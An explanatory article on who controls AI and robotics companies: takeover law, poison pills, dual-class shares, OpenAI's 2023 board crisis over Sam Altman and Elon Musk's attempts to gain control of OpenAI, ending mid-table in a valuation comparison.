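# Hostile takeovers, boardroom disputes and control of AI and robotics companies

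## What does it mean to control an AI or robotics company?

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which has merged with the AI developer xAI. Others, such as Tesla, Boston Dynamics, KUKA and ABB Robotics, build robots. Whoever controls one of these companies can decide what it builds, releases and stops. This includes safety decisions, meaning decisions to train, release, restrict, delay or withdraw a powerful AI system because of its risks. Founders, investors, rival companies and governments have all contested control of such companies in boardrooms, in courts and on the stock market.

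Control of a company is the power to choose a majority of its directors, and through them its chief executive and policies. Control is different from ownership, and a founder with a tenth of the shares may control a company even when other investors hold most of its value.

### Shareholders, directors and the chief executive

A share usually gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote. Shareholders use their votes to elect directors and to approve a few large steps, such as a merger. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching texts for law students, explains that only the board has the authority to manage a company, even though people like to think that shareholders own and run it. This rule comes from section 141 of Delaware's corporation law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, but every US state has an equivalent rule.

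The board in turn appoints a chief executive to run the company day to day. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. Under the business judgment rule, judges will not second-guess such a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted with care and in good faith.

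Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. Buying shares therefore gives an investor a say in who runs the company only if those shares carry votes, and some do not. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that earn the same returns as ordinary shares but have no vote except where the law requires one.

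Control does not always require a majority of the votes. Where thousands of small investors hold the shares and many of them never vote, a single large holder can decide elections with much less than half. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a controlling stockholder is someone with a majority of the votes, the right to name most of the directors, or at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to have the same power in practice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.12b–2 Definitions* (2024), which apply to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set no minimum share of the votes and define control as the power to direct management and policies, whether through votes, by contract or otherwise. For reviews of foreign investment, eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* includes power that comes from a "dominant minority" of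 the votes. A foreign investor with 30 percent could therefore fall short of Delaware's one-third test and still count as a controller in a US review of the purchase.

### How control changes hands

In an agreed merger, the buyer negotiates with the target company's board. The Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* subchapter requires the board to first adopt a resolution that approves the agreement and declares it advisable. The company then gives its shareholders at least 20 days' notice of a meeting, where holders of a majority of all outstanding voting shares must vote in favour. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no. Because shareholders can vote only after the board adopts its resolution, an unwilling board can stop a merger by declining to approve it.

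A tender offer goes around the board. The buyer offers to purchase shares directly from the shareholders, generally on condition that enough of them accept. It is the classic tool of a hostile takeover, an attempt to gain control of a company against the wishes of its board, but friendly buyers use it too. If the board has signed a merger agreement that provides for this route, and the offer brings in as many shares as a merger vote would have needed, the merger can follow without a vote. Holders who did not sell then receive the same price as those who did. Neither Congress nor the SEC has formally defined a tender offer, according to Baker McKenzie's *Takeover Tactics*, so practitioners rely on tests that judges have developed. (The same words describe a sale that a company arranges so that its employees can sell some of their shares. Such sales are not bids for control.)

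SEC rules let some friendly buyers complete a tender offer faster than a hostile bidder can. A tender offer for shares normally has to stay open for at least 20 business days. On April 16, 2026, the SEC cut this to 10 business days for some offers, according to Debevoise's *SEC Exemptive Order Reduces Minimum Tender Offer Period* (2026). If the target files public reports, the offer must be entirely in cash at a fixed price. An outside buyer qualifies only if it has negotiated a merger agreement or something similar with the target, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Cuts Minimum Tender Offer Period in Half for Equity Securities* (2026). A hostile bidder must still keep its offer open for at least 20 business days, which gives the target's board more time to organise its defence or look for another buyer.

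A proxy fight is a campaign to replace directors by winning shareholders' votes. Shareholders who do not attend a meeting can authorise someone else, a proxy, to vote for them, and the challenger asks for that authority so that it can vote for its own candidates. If those candidates win most of the seats, the challenger controls the board, however few shares it owns. Bidders often need a proxy fight as well as an offer to buy shares, because a new board can accept an offer that the old one refused.

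Finally, the board can dismiss the chief executive without anyone buying shares or calling a shareholders' meeting. Under the Delaware Code's default rules, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can pass a motion, unless the company's own rules require more. Strictly speaking, a dismissal is a use of control rather than a change of control, since the same people still choose the directors, but it can change a company's direction very quickly. It can also fail, because a chief executive who holds most of the votes can remove the directors who voted for the dismissal, and other people the company depends on may have enough leverage to make the board reverse its decision.

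### Poison pills and staggered boards

A poison pill is a plan that lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if one buyer acquires more than a set stake, which dilutes the buyer. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and its pill takes effect when anyone passes 15 percent. A bidder buys 16 shares. Each of the other 84 shares now gives its holder the right to buy one new share for $5. If they all do, the company has 184 shares, and the bidder's stake falls from 16 percent to 8.7 percent. The $420 of new money brings the company's value to $1,420, or about $7.70 a share, so the bidder's $160 holding is now worth about $123. A bidder who foresees this loss will stop below the threshold and ask the board to withdraw the pill. The pill therefore gives the board the same veto over a large share purchase that it already has over a merger.

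A poison pill does not stop a proxy fight, and a bidder who wins a majority of the board can have the new directors withdraw the pill. A staggered board helps incumbents by delaying this, because only some of its seats, usually a third, come up for election each year. On a staggered board of nine, a challenger who wins every contest has three seats after the first annual meeting and six after the second. Delaware law also makes it harder to remove the other directors before their terms end. Holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove directors without giving a reason, but if the board is staggered they need cause, unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

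Air Products, an industrial gas company, ran into both defences when it bid for Airgas. It made a public all-cash offer of $60 a share in February 2010, later raised it to $70, and won a third of the board's seats in an election. The pill still blocked the purchase (Akin Gump, *Delaware Court Upholds Airgas Board’s Use of Poison Pill*, 2011). Even Air Products' three nominees joined the other directors in rejecting $70 as too low. The judge, Chandler (2011), ended the contest with his ruling in *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*. He held that the power to defeat an inadequate hostile offer lies with the board, provided that the directors can satisfy a court about their good faith and the threat they see. He added that he personally thought the pill had already served its purpose, since the shareholders knew all they needed to know, but that precedent bound him.

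*The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) examined hostile bids from 1996 to 2000 and found none that succeeded through a shareholder vote against an "effective" staggered board, meaning one that a bidder could not circumvent. NBER's summary of the research, *The Powerful Anti-takeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), reports that such a board raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 percent. The size of this effect is less certain than its direction, because the bids are about 25 years old and companies with staggered boards may have differed from the rest in other ways. Large US companies have since mostly moved to electing every director each year, but Anthropic plans to stagger its board once most of its founders have left, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

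### Dual-class shares

Poison pills and staggered boards delay a bidder. Dual-class shares, in which some shares carry more votes than others, can prevent a bidder from gaining control at all.

The arithmetic is short. Let one holder own a fraction *f* of all the shares, with *k* votes on each, while every other share has one vote. For each share in the company, the holder has *kf* votes and everybody else together has 1 − *f*. The holder's part of the total vote is therefore

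*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*).

If a founder owns 10 percent of a company's shares with ten votes each, and the other shares have one vote each, the founder has (10 × 0.1) / (10 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 52.6 percent of the votes. A bidder who bought all the other shares would own 90 percent of the company but have only 47.4 percent of the votes, so the founder could outvote the bidder in every election.

A shareholder may own a fraction *f* of a company's shares, with *k* votes each, while all other shares have one vote each. That shareholder has a majority of the votes when *kf* is greater than 1 − *f*, or equivalently when *f* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes a share, the holding must be more than one-eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1 percent. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) gives the example of a company with 1,000 shares, where the controller's 91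 ten-vote shares carry 910 votes and the public's 909 ordinary shares carry 909.

| Votes on each of the holder's shares | Stake the holder must exceed to keep a majority | Votes of a holder with 10% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 35.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 52.6% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 69.0% |

The formula assumes that one person holds all the high-vote shares. Early investors and employees often hold some too, which reduces the founder's voting power. In many companies, though, a high-vote share becomes an ordinary one when sold, so the founder's voting power tends to grow over time as other holders sell more than the founder does.

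Some charters fix a shareholder's portion of the votes or board seats directly, rather than through a ratio of votes per share. Ford's founding family has 40 percent of the votes regardless of how many shares it owns, and by early 2015 it owned 1.78 percent. The family behind the New York Times Company elects 70 percent of the board with less than 11 percent of the equity. Bebchuk and Kastiel examined 122 US companies that had controllers and dual-class structures in 2017, and found that over 80 percent of the controllers could cut their stakes below 10 percent without losing control. They object that a small stake weakens a controller's incentives to run the company well. Managers of a company with no controller are disciplined by the threat of replacement, and a majority owner bears most of the loss in share value from a bad decision. A controller with a 5 percent stake does not face that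 threat and bears only a small part of the loss.

Investors still buy such shares. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Ritter's figures also show that since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. But shareholder returns are a limited guide to safety, because much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on people who own no shares.

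AI developers use both main approaches. Holders of SpaceX's ten-vote shares also have a separate right to elect most of the board, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each company calls itself a controlled company, the stock exchange's term for a listed company in which one holder or group elects most directors. That status exempts it from some of the exchange's governance rules.

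### Public benefit corporations and nonprofit control

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's commercial company. This form doesn't change who chooses the directors, and the duty it gives them is hard to enforce. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors meet the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests. In an unlisted company, those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares, which would be worth $10 billion in a company valued at $500 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough.

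Nonprofit control changes who chooses a company's directors. The company's charter can give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and the founders can give that right to a body with no financial stake in the outcome. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. At Anthropic, a body of financially disinterested trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. A nonprofit of this kind has no shares, so a bidder cannot buy it with a tender offer. Delaware law also bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a public benefit corporation. Anyone who wants control has to persuade the nonprofit's board members, replace them, or find a court or public official with power over them.

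### What a new controller acquires

Whoever controls a majority of the board has authority over everything the company owns and does. An AI company's central asset is its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A controller with the weights and enough chips can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. Access to chips comes largely through long contracts for computing power, which also bind the new controller. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. The controller can also rewrite the policy on when a model is safe enough to release, and can enlarge, shrink or dissolve the safety team through its budget. In a robotics company, the controller takes charge of the robots' software, including that of robots already working in customers' factories and homes if they accept remote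 updates. The controller has less power over staff, because it can dismiss researchers but cannot make them stay. If the company's value depends on a few hundred researchers, their threat to leave together can outweigh a board vote.

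## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman?

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday, November 17, 2023. The directors had full legal authority to do this, and no shareholder could outvote them. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were giving up their seats.

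### Who controlled OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a commercial company under the nonprofit to raise money from investors while limiting their returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year in return for a share of future profits, capped at 100 times its investment, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in an email at the time that she doubted such a high cap was "terribly constraining".

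The commercial company's operating agreement gave OpenAI's mission precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit", in a clause quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a form of AI more capable than people, is safe and benefits everyone. The nonprofit's directors also governed the commercial company and had no duty to maximise investors' returns. They chose any new directors, so investors could not vote to replace them.

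Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023 but had no seat on the board. GeekWire, a technology news site whose reporters read more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, describes a 2019 memo on "Major Decisions" such as mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. These decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, which gave it a contractual veto. GeekWire does not list the dismissal of a chief executive among these decisions, and the directors did not consult Microsoft before dismissing Altman.

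The board had six members. Altman was one, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, was its chairman. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and the chief scientist, also had a seat. The other three were independent directors who held no shares in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

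Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Several directors then left in quick succession, which made four votes out of six possible.

Altman's side could easily have gained a majority on the board instead. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. On a board of five without Toner, Altman and Brockman would have needed only one more vote for a majority. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), argued that Altman could then have appointed friendly directors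 and kept control of the board permanently. Gwern inferred this from the vote count, which cannot establish what Altman intended but helps explain why the other directors might have felt they had little time.

### From the dismissal to the return

The independent directors had been discussing Altman with Sutskever, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. He also feared that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear". A second memo criticised Brockman.

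Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on November 16 all four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. They told Murati that evening. The next day she called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, about 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon.

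OpenAI (2023) immediately published the board's announcement, which said the directors had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay in his job and report to the new chief executive. He resigned within hours, as did head of research Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers.

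Over the weekend the directors considered a merger with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI in 2020. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic made the first approach. He remembered a call on Saturday or Sunday in which Anthropic's leaders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. Drew notes in The Information that the deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it and recalled Toner as the most supportive director. The talks ended very quickly. Microsoft had a veto over mergers, so the deal would probably have needed its consent.

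Meanwhile, Microsoft was preparing a subsidiary for Altman, Microsoft RAI Inc., and its lawyers had drawn up the papers by Saturday evening. On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who by then wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming service Twitch. He was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

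Employees responded with a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors stepped down. Within days, more than 750 of about 770 employees had signed it. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed, three days after he had helped to dismiss Altman.

By Tuesday, November 21, the argument was about who would sit on the next board. Altman texted Nadella and Scott to ask about possible directors. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to one candidate, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. At the trial in 2026, Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and the investor Bing Gordon because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors, GeekWire reported. He added that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them.

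Altman proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was "too risky", but Altman accepted him, and OpenAI announced the agreement that night. Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board and agreed to an investigation into his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat, which let its representative attend meetings and read confidential papers, according to TechCentral's *Microsoft to take non-voting position on OpenAI board* (2023).

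### Why legal power was not enough

No court overturned the dismissal. The old directors appointed their own successors, as Taylor pointed out at the 2026 trial. They gave up control because they came to expect that there would be little of OpenAI left to govern if they kept it.

The staff could withhold their work, and nearly everyone had threatened to leave at once. Each new signature made it less attractive to be one of the few who stayed, which gave others more reason to sign.

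Employees also had a financial reason to sign the letter. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale depended on buyers still accepting that price, and OpenAI would hardly have been worth that much without its leaders or researchers. This does not prove that employees signed for the money. Sutskever, who owned shares himself, denied under oath that he had worried about losing them. At the trial, he said he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

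Other investors could also refuse to finance OpenAI in future. The nonprofit had no duty to shareholders, but it still needed investors' capital because training larger models takes more computing power than donations were likely to buy. Sutskever testified that "if there is no funding, there is no big computer," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

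Microsoft had the strongest position of any outsider. It was OpenAI's largest investor and exclusive cloud provider, and it held a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. It did not publicly threaten to withdraw any of this. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) wrote on November 19 that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership. Microsoft's offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff changed the negotiation. Microsoft put the cost of taking on the staff, including their unvested shares, at roughly $25 billion. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had offered up to $29 billion, according to Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*.

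Nadella denied that he had demanded Altman's return, and he may not have needed to. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said it made the threat of a mass departure believable and gave Altman much more leverage. Nadella described his aim as defensive, saying he feared that the researchers would otherwise join competitors or start their own company.

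The offer also weakened the board's last option, letting OpenAI fall apart. When executives warned that the company would not survive without Altman, Toner replied, as Sutskever recalled, that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Murati told Altman in a text message that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Letting the company collapse would make sense if that stopped work the directors considered unsafe in Altman's hands. But with Microsoft's offer, the same people would have continued much the same work under Altman, at a company with no nonprofit board above it. The directors would have lost whatever influence they still had over how it was done.

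The board had also prepared badly. It gave Murati less than a day to prepare for the job and Microsoft only minutes' notice. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision before she would serve, and that Murati never told her own team how much her complaints had contributed to it. Toner complained that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she was the wind". The board's plan depended on Murati's support, but the board had not made sure of it first.

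The directors had not tested their evidence in a way that would convince other people. Sutskever's memo suggested colleagues they could talk to, but he knew of no such conversations. He had not checked Murati's stories with the people involved because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had assumed that employees would not feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal.

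Secrecy explains part of this. If the directors had interviewed a dozen executives, Altman would very likely have heard about it and might have found a way to change the board first. Secrecy mattered much less after they had acted, but they still gave staff and investors no concrete example of what Altman had done. In their second statement, on Sunday, they repeated that his lack of transparency had kept them from supervising the company. Nadella said he could not get a clear answer from them in private either. The board was asking employees to trust a judgement it would not explain, while Altman's supporters could offer them their jobs, their shares and a familiar leader.

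### Why did the directors dismiss him?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the dismissal. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. It also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but too hastily and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

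The summary is more favourable to the old board than its conclusion about Altman suggests. WilmerHale accepted that the November 17 announcement stated the directors' reasons accurately, and Taylor told reporters that the review had found they acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot see which accusations the lawyers examined or what they concluded about each one. Taylor and Summers, who commissioned the review, had joined the board in a settlement that Altman helped to negotiate. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but the way they were appointed is still a reason to want the evidence as well as the summary.

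Toner has described the problem in much the same terms since 2023, adding detail each time. Fortune (2023) reported that she first told the Wall Street Journal that the aim of dismissing Altman was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". She also accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to bring him back. *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* quotes a 2024 podcast in which she said the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company, and that he had given them inaccurate information about its safety processes "on multiple occasions". She told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the board could not do its job without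 a chief executive it trusted.

At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Jurors also heard a former director describe a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

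Murati's testimony agrees less closely with Toner's. Murati said Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. But she called her concerns "completely management related" and had campaigned for his return.

Altman rejected the claim that he was dishonest. He testified that the board had given him little justification beyond claiming he had not been forthcoming, Quartz (2026) reports. He said the directors had discussed a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was released as a "research preview" of existing technology, but conceded that he had probably not emailed them about the release. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a 2026 New Yorker article about a call soon after the dismissal. According to people on the call, the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception and he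 replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine he did not recall saying it. Nadella suspected jealousy or miscommunication among OpenAI's leaders.

These accounts overlap more than the debate about them suggests. The directors do not claim that they dismissed Altman to stop a particular dangerous product, which is consistent with WilmerHale's findings. But some of the information they say he withheld or misstated was about safety, and a board needs reliable information about safety reviews to make good safety decisions. WilmerHale's summary treats trust and safety as separate explanations, but in Toner's account, the board lost trust in Altman partly over safety.

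One accusation in Sutskever's memo shows how hard the underlying facts are to settle. He wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about senior colleague Jason Kwon's views on the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. Under questioning, Sutskever said that he had heard this from Murati and had never asked Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in dispute, had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but nothing that changed his view of the episode.

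It remains unproven whether Altman set out to deceive the board or was careless about keeping it informed. There is better evidence that the directors sincerely believed he had misled them, since WilmerHale accepted the reasons they gave and they have stood by those reasons under oath. The witnesses also had their own interests. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, while Toner was defending a decision that had cost her a seat on the board. The jury's verdict for OpenAI in May 2026 did not settle whether Altman had deceived the board, because it concerned Musk's claims and not the merits of the dismissal.

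### OpenAI's leaders since the dismissal

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested during the crisis; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

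Sutskever left in 2024 and founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence. Murati has also left. Summers resigned from the board in November 2025, after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. By May 2026 the nonprofit had eight directors, including Altman.

Altman was still chief executive in August 2026, when Heath interviewed the company's leaders about their plans (*Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, 2026). Brockman, who had resigned within hours of losing his board seat in 2023, was again its president. In September he spoke for OpenAI about its Astra model and its work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, in an interview with Thompson (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, 2026).

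## Could an outsider take over OpenAI against its board's wishes?

An outsider cannot take over OpenAI by buying shares, because the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors has no shareholders. Employees and Microsoft pushed the board into reversing Altman's dismissal in 2023, but they already worked for the company or had invested in it. An outsider would have to persuade the nonprofit's directors to give up control, or persuade a court to take it from them. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, has tried both. In 2023 he started a competitor, xAI, which has since merged into SpaceX.

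### Musk's attempt to gain control in 2017 and 2018

In November 2015 Altman emailed Musk a plan for the organisation that became OpenAI. The bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, so whoever controlled the board would also have controlled the organisation's most important safety decisions. Musk replied that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would probably work better, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with him.

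Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. By then the founders had concluded they needed far more. In July 2017 Sutskever proposed going from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI. After a meeting that month, Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit form had been right early on but might no longer be. On August 11 OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

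The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and majority owner. Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI, told Brockman on September 4 that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about a stake of 50 to 60 percent. On September 15 Musk registered a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., as the proposed new home for the work. Altman later testified that Musk had at one stage asked for 90 percent, according to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed*.

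Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk would have appointed four of 12 directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would each have had one seat. Musk's four would have been a third of the full board, but a majority while the other five seats were empty. This fits OpenAI's description of his demand as "initial board control".

Musk told jurors in 2026 that he had expected his majority stake to shrink quickly as other investors bought shares. That is plausible, since a company that needed billions of dollars would have had to issue a lot of stock. However, the board decides when to issue shares and on what terms. Musk would have had the most influence over the board while it was making those decisions, so he would have lost control only if he had let that happen.

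Musk's co-founders had other reasons to worry. OpenAI recalls in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that he said he wanted $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars, and that he needed full control because he had been "burned" without it before. The co-founders also asked what would happen to OpenAI after his death. Bloomberg Government reports that Altman testified that Musk had not thought about it much but suggested control might pass to his children. Altman said he "didn't feel comfortable with that."

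Musk stopped funding OpenAI during the talks, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman helped pay salaries, according to OpenAI. The other founders still refused Musk's terms. In October Zilis relayed a different proposal, under which they would commit to the nonprofit, give Musk two more board seats, and promise to stay for a set period and not to recruit the nonprofit's staff for a rival venture. Brockman and Sutskever considered this proposal but never accepted it.

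Musk then argued that OpenAI should merge into Tesla, the carmaker he ran. In early February 2018 he forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", calling this "exactly right". Profits from cars would have paid for computing power, and Tesla's board would have gained authority over OpenAI's research. Brockman's notes from November 2017 record that he and Sutskever preferred a new public benefit corporation to the existing nonprofit, and the nonprofit to Tesla. Musk resigned in February 2018. Altman testified that Musk had given OpenAI "a zero percent chance of success" without massive investment, according to Courthouse News' *Altman testifies Musk wanted control of OpenAI*.

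OpenAI chose which of these documents to publish while defending itself against Musk. Musk's lawyers published other parts of the same notes. In one entry from November 2017, Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out" and that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replies that Brockman was worrying about accepting Musk's conditions and then breaking them, and that nobody did so. The two sides still disagree about who was honest with whom, but they agree that the founders discussed a majority stake for Musk and that the talks failed.

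Musk's money gave him leverage over OpenAI but no way to force a deal. The project was worth little to him without Sutskever, Brockman and the other researchers, and they could leave too. Brockman's list of options that November included "us quitting and doing our own thing".

### The $97.4 billion bid

Seven years later, Musk tried to buy the control he had failed to negotiate. On February 10, 2025, a group of investors led by xAI sent OpenAI's board an unsolicited offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled the commercial company, as Engadget's *OpenAI's board 'unanimously' rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 billion takeover bid* (2025) recounts. The group included the investment firms Valor Equity Partners, Baron Capital and 8VC. They offered cash for all the nonprofit's assets, including its authority over the commercial company, but did not offer to buy out Microsoft, the employees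 or the other investors. In their letter of intent, they asked for access to OpenAI's books and key staff before any purchase. The offer was due to expire on May 10.

Two days later Musk's lawyers told the federal court in Oakland, where he was already suing OpenAI, that the investors would withdraw if the board preserved the charity's mission and stopped its conversion. Under the planned conversion, the nonprofit would give up control of the commercial company in return for shares. A charity cannot simply give away valuable assets, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing whether the nonprofit would get a fair price. Until Musk's bid, the main evidence of what the nonprofit's position was worth had come from OpenAI and its investors, who would benefit from a low figure. The cash offer gave the attorneys general an outside figure to compare with OpenAI's.

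Investors had valued OpenAI's commercial company at $157 billion in October 2024, and press reports suggested that the nonprofit would receive about a quarter of it, or roughly $40 billion, which was less than half the $97.4 billion bid. To match the bid at that valuation, OpenAI would have had to give the nonprofit 62 percent of the shares, leaving 38 percent for everyone else. As OpenAI's valuation rose, a smaller share would have been enough.

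| Valuation of OpenAI's commercial company | Value of a 26 percent stake | Stake needed to match the bid |
|---|---|---|
| $157 billion (October 2024) | $41 billion | 62% |
| $300 billion (March 2025) | $78 billion | 32% |
| $500 billion (October 2025) | $130 billion | 19% |

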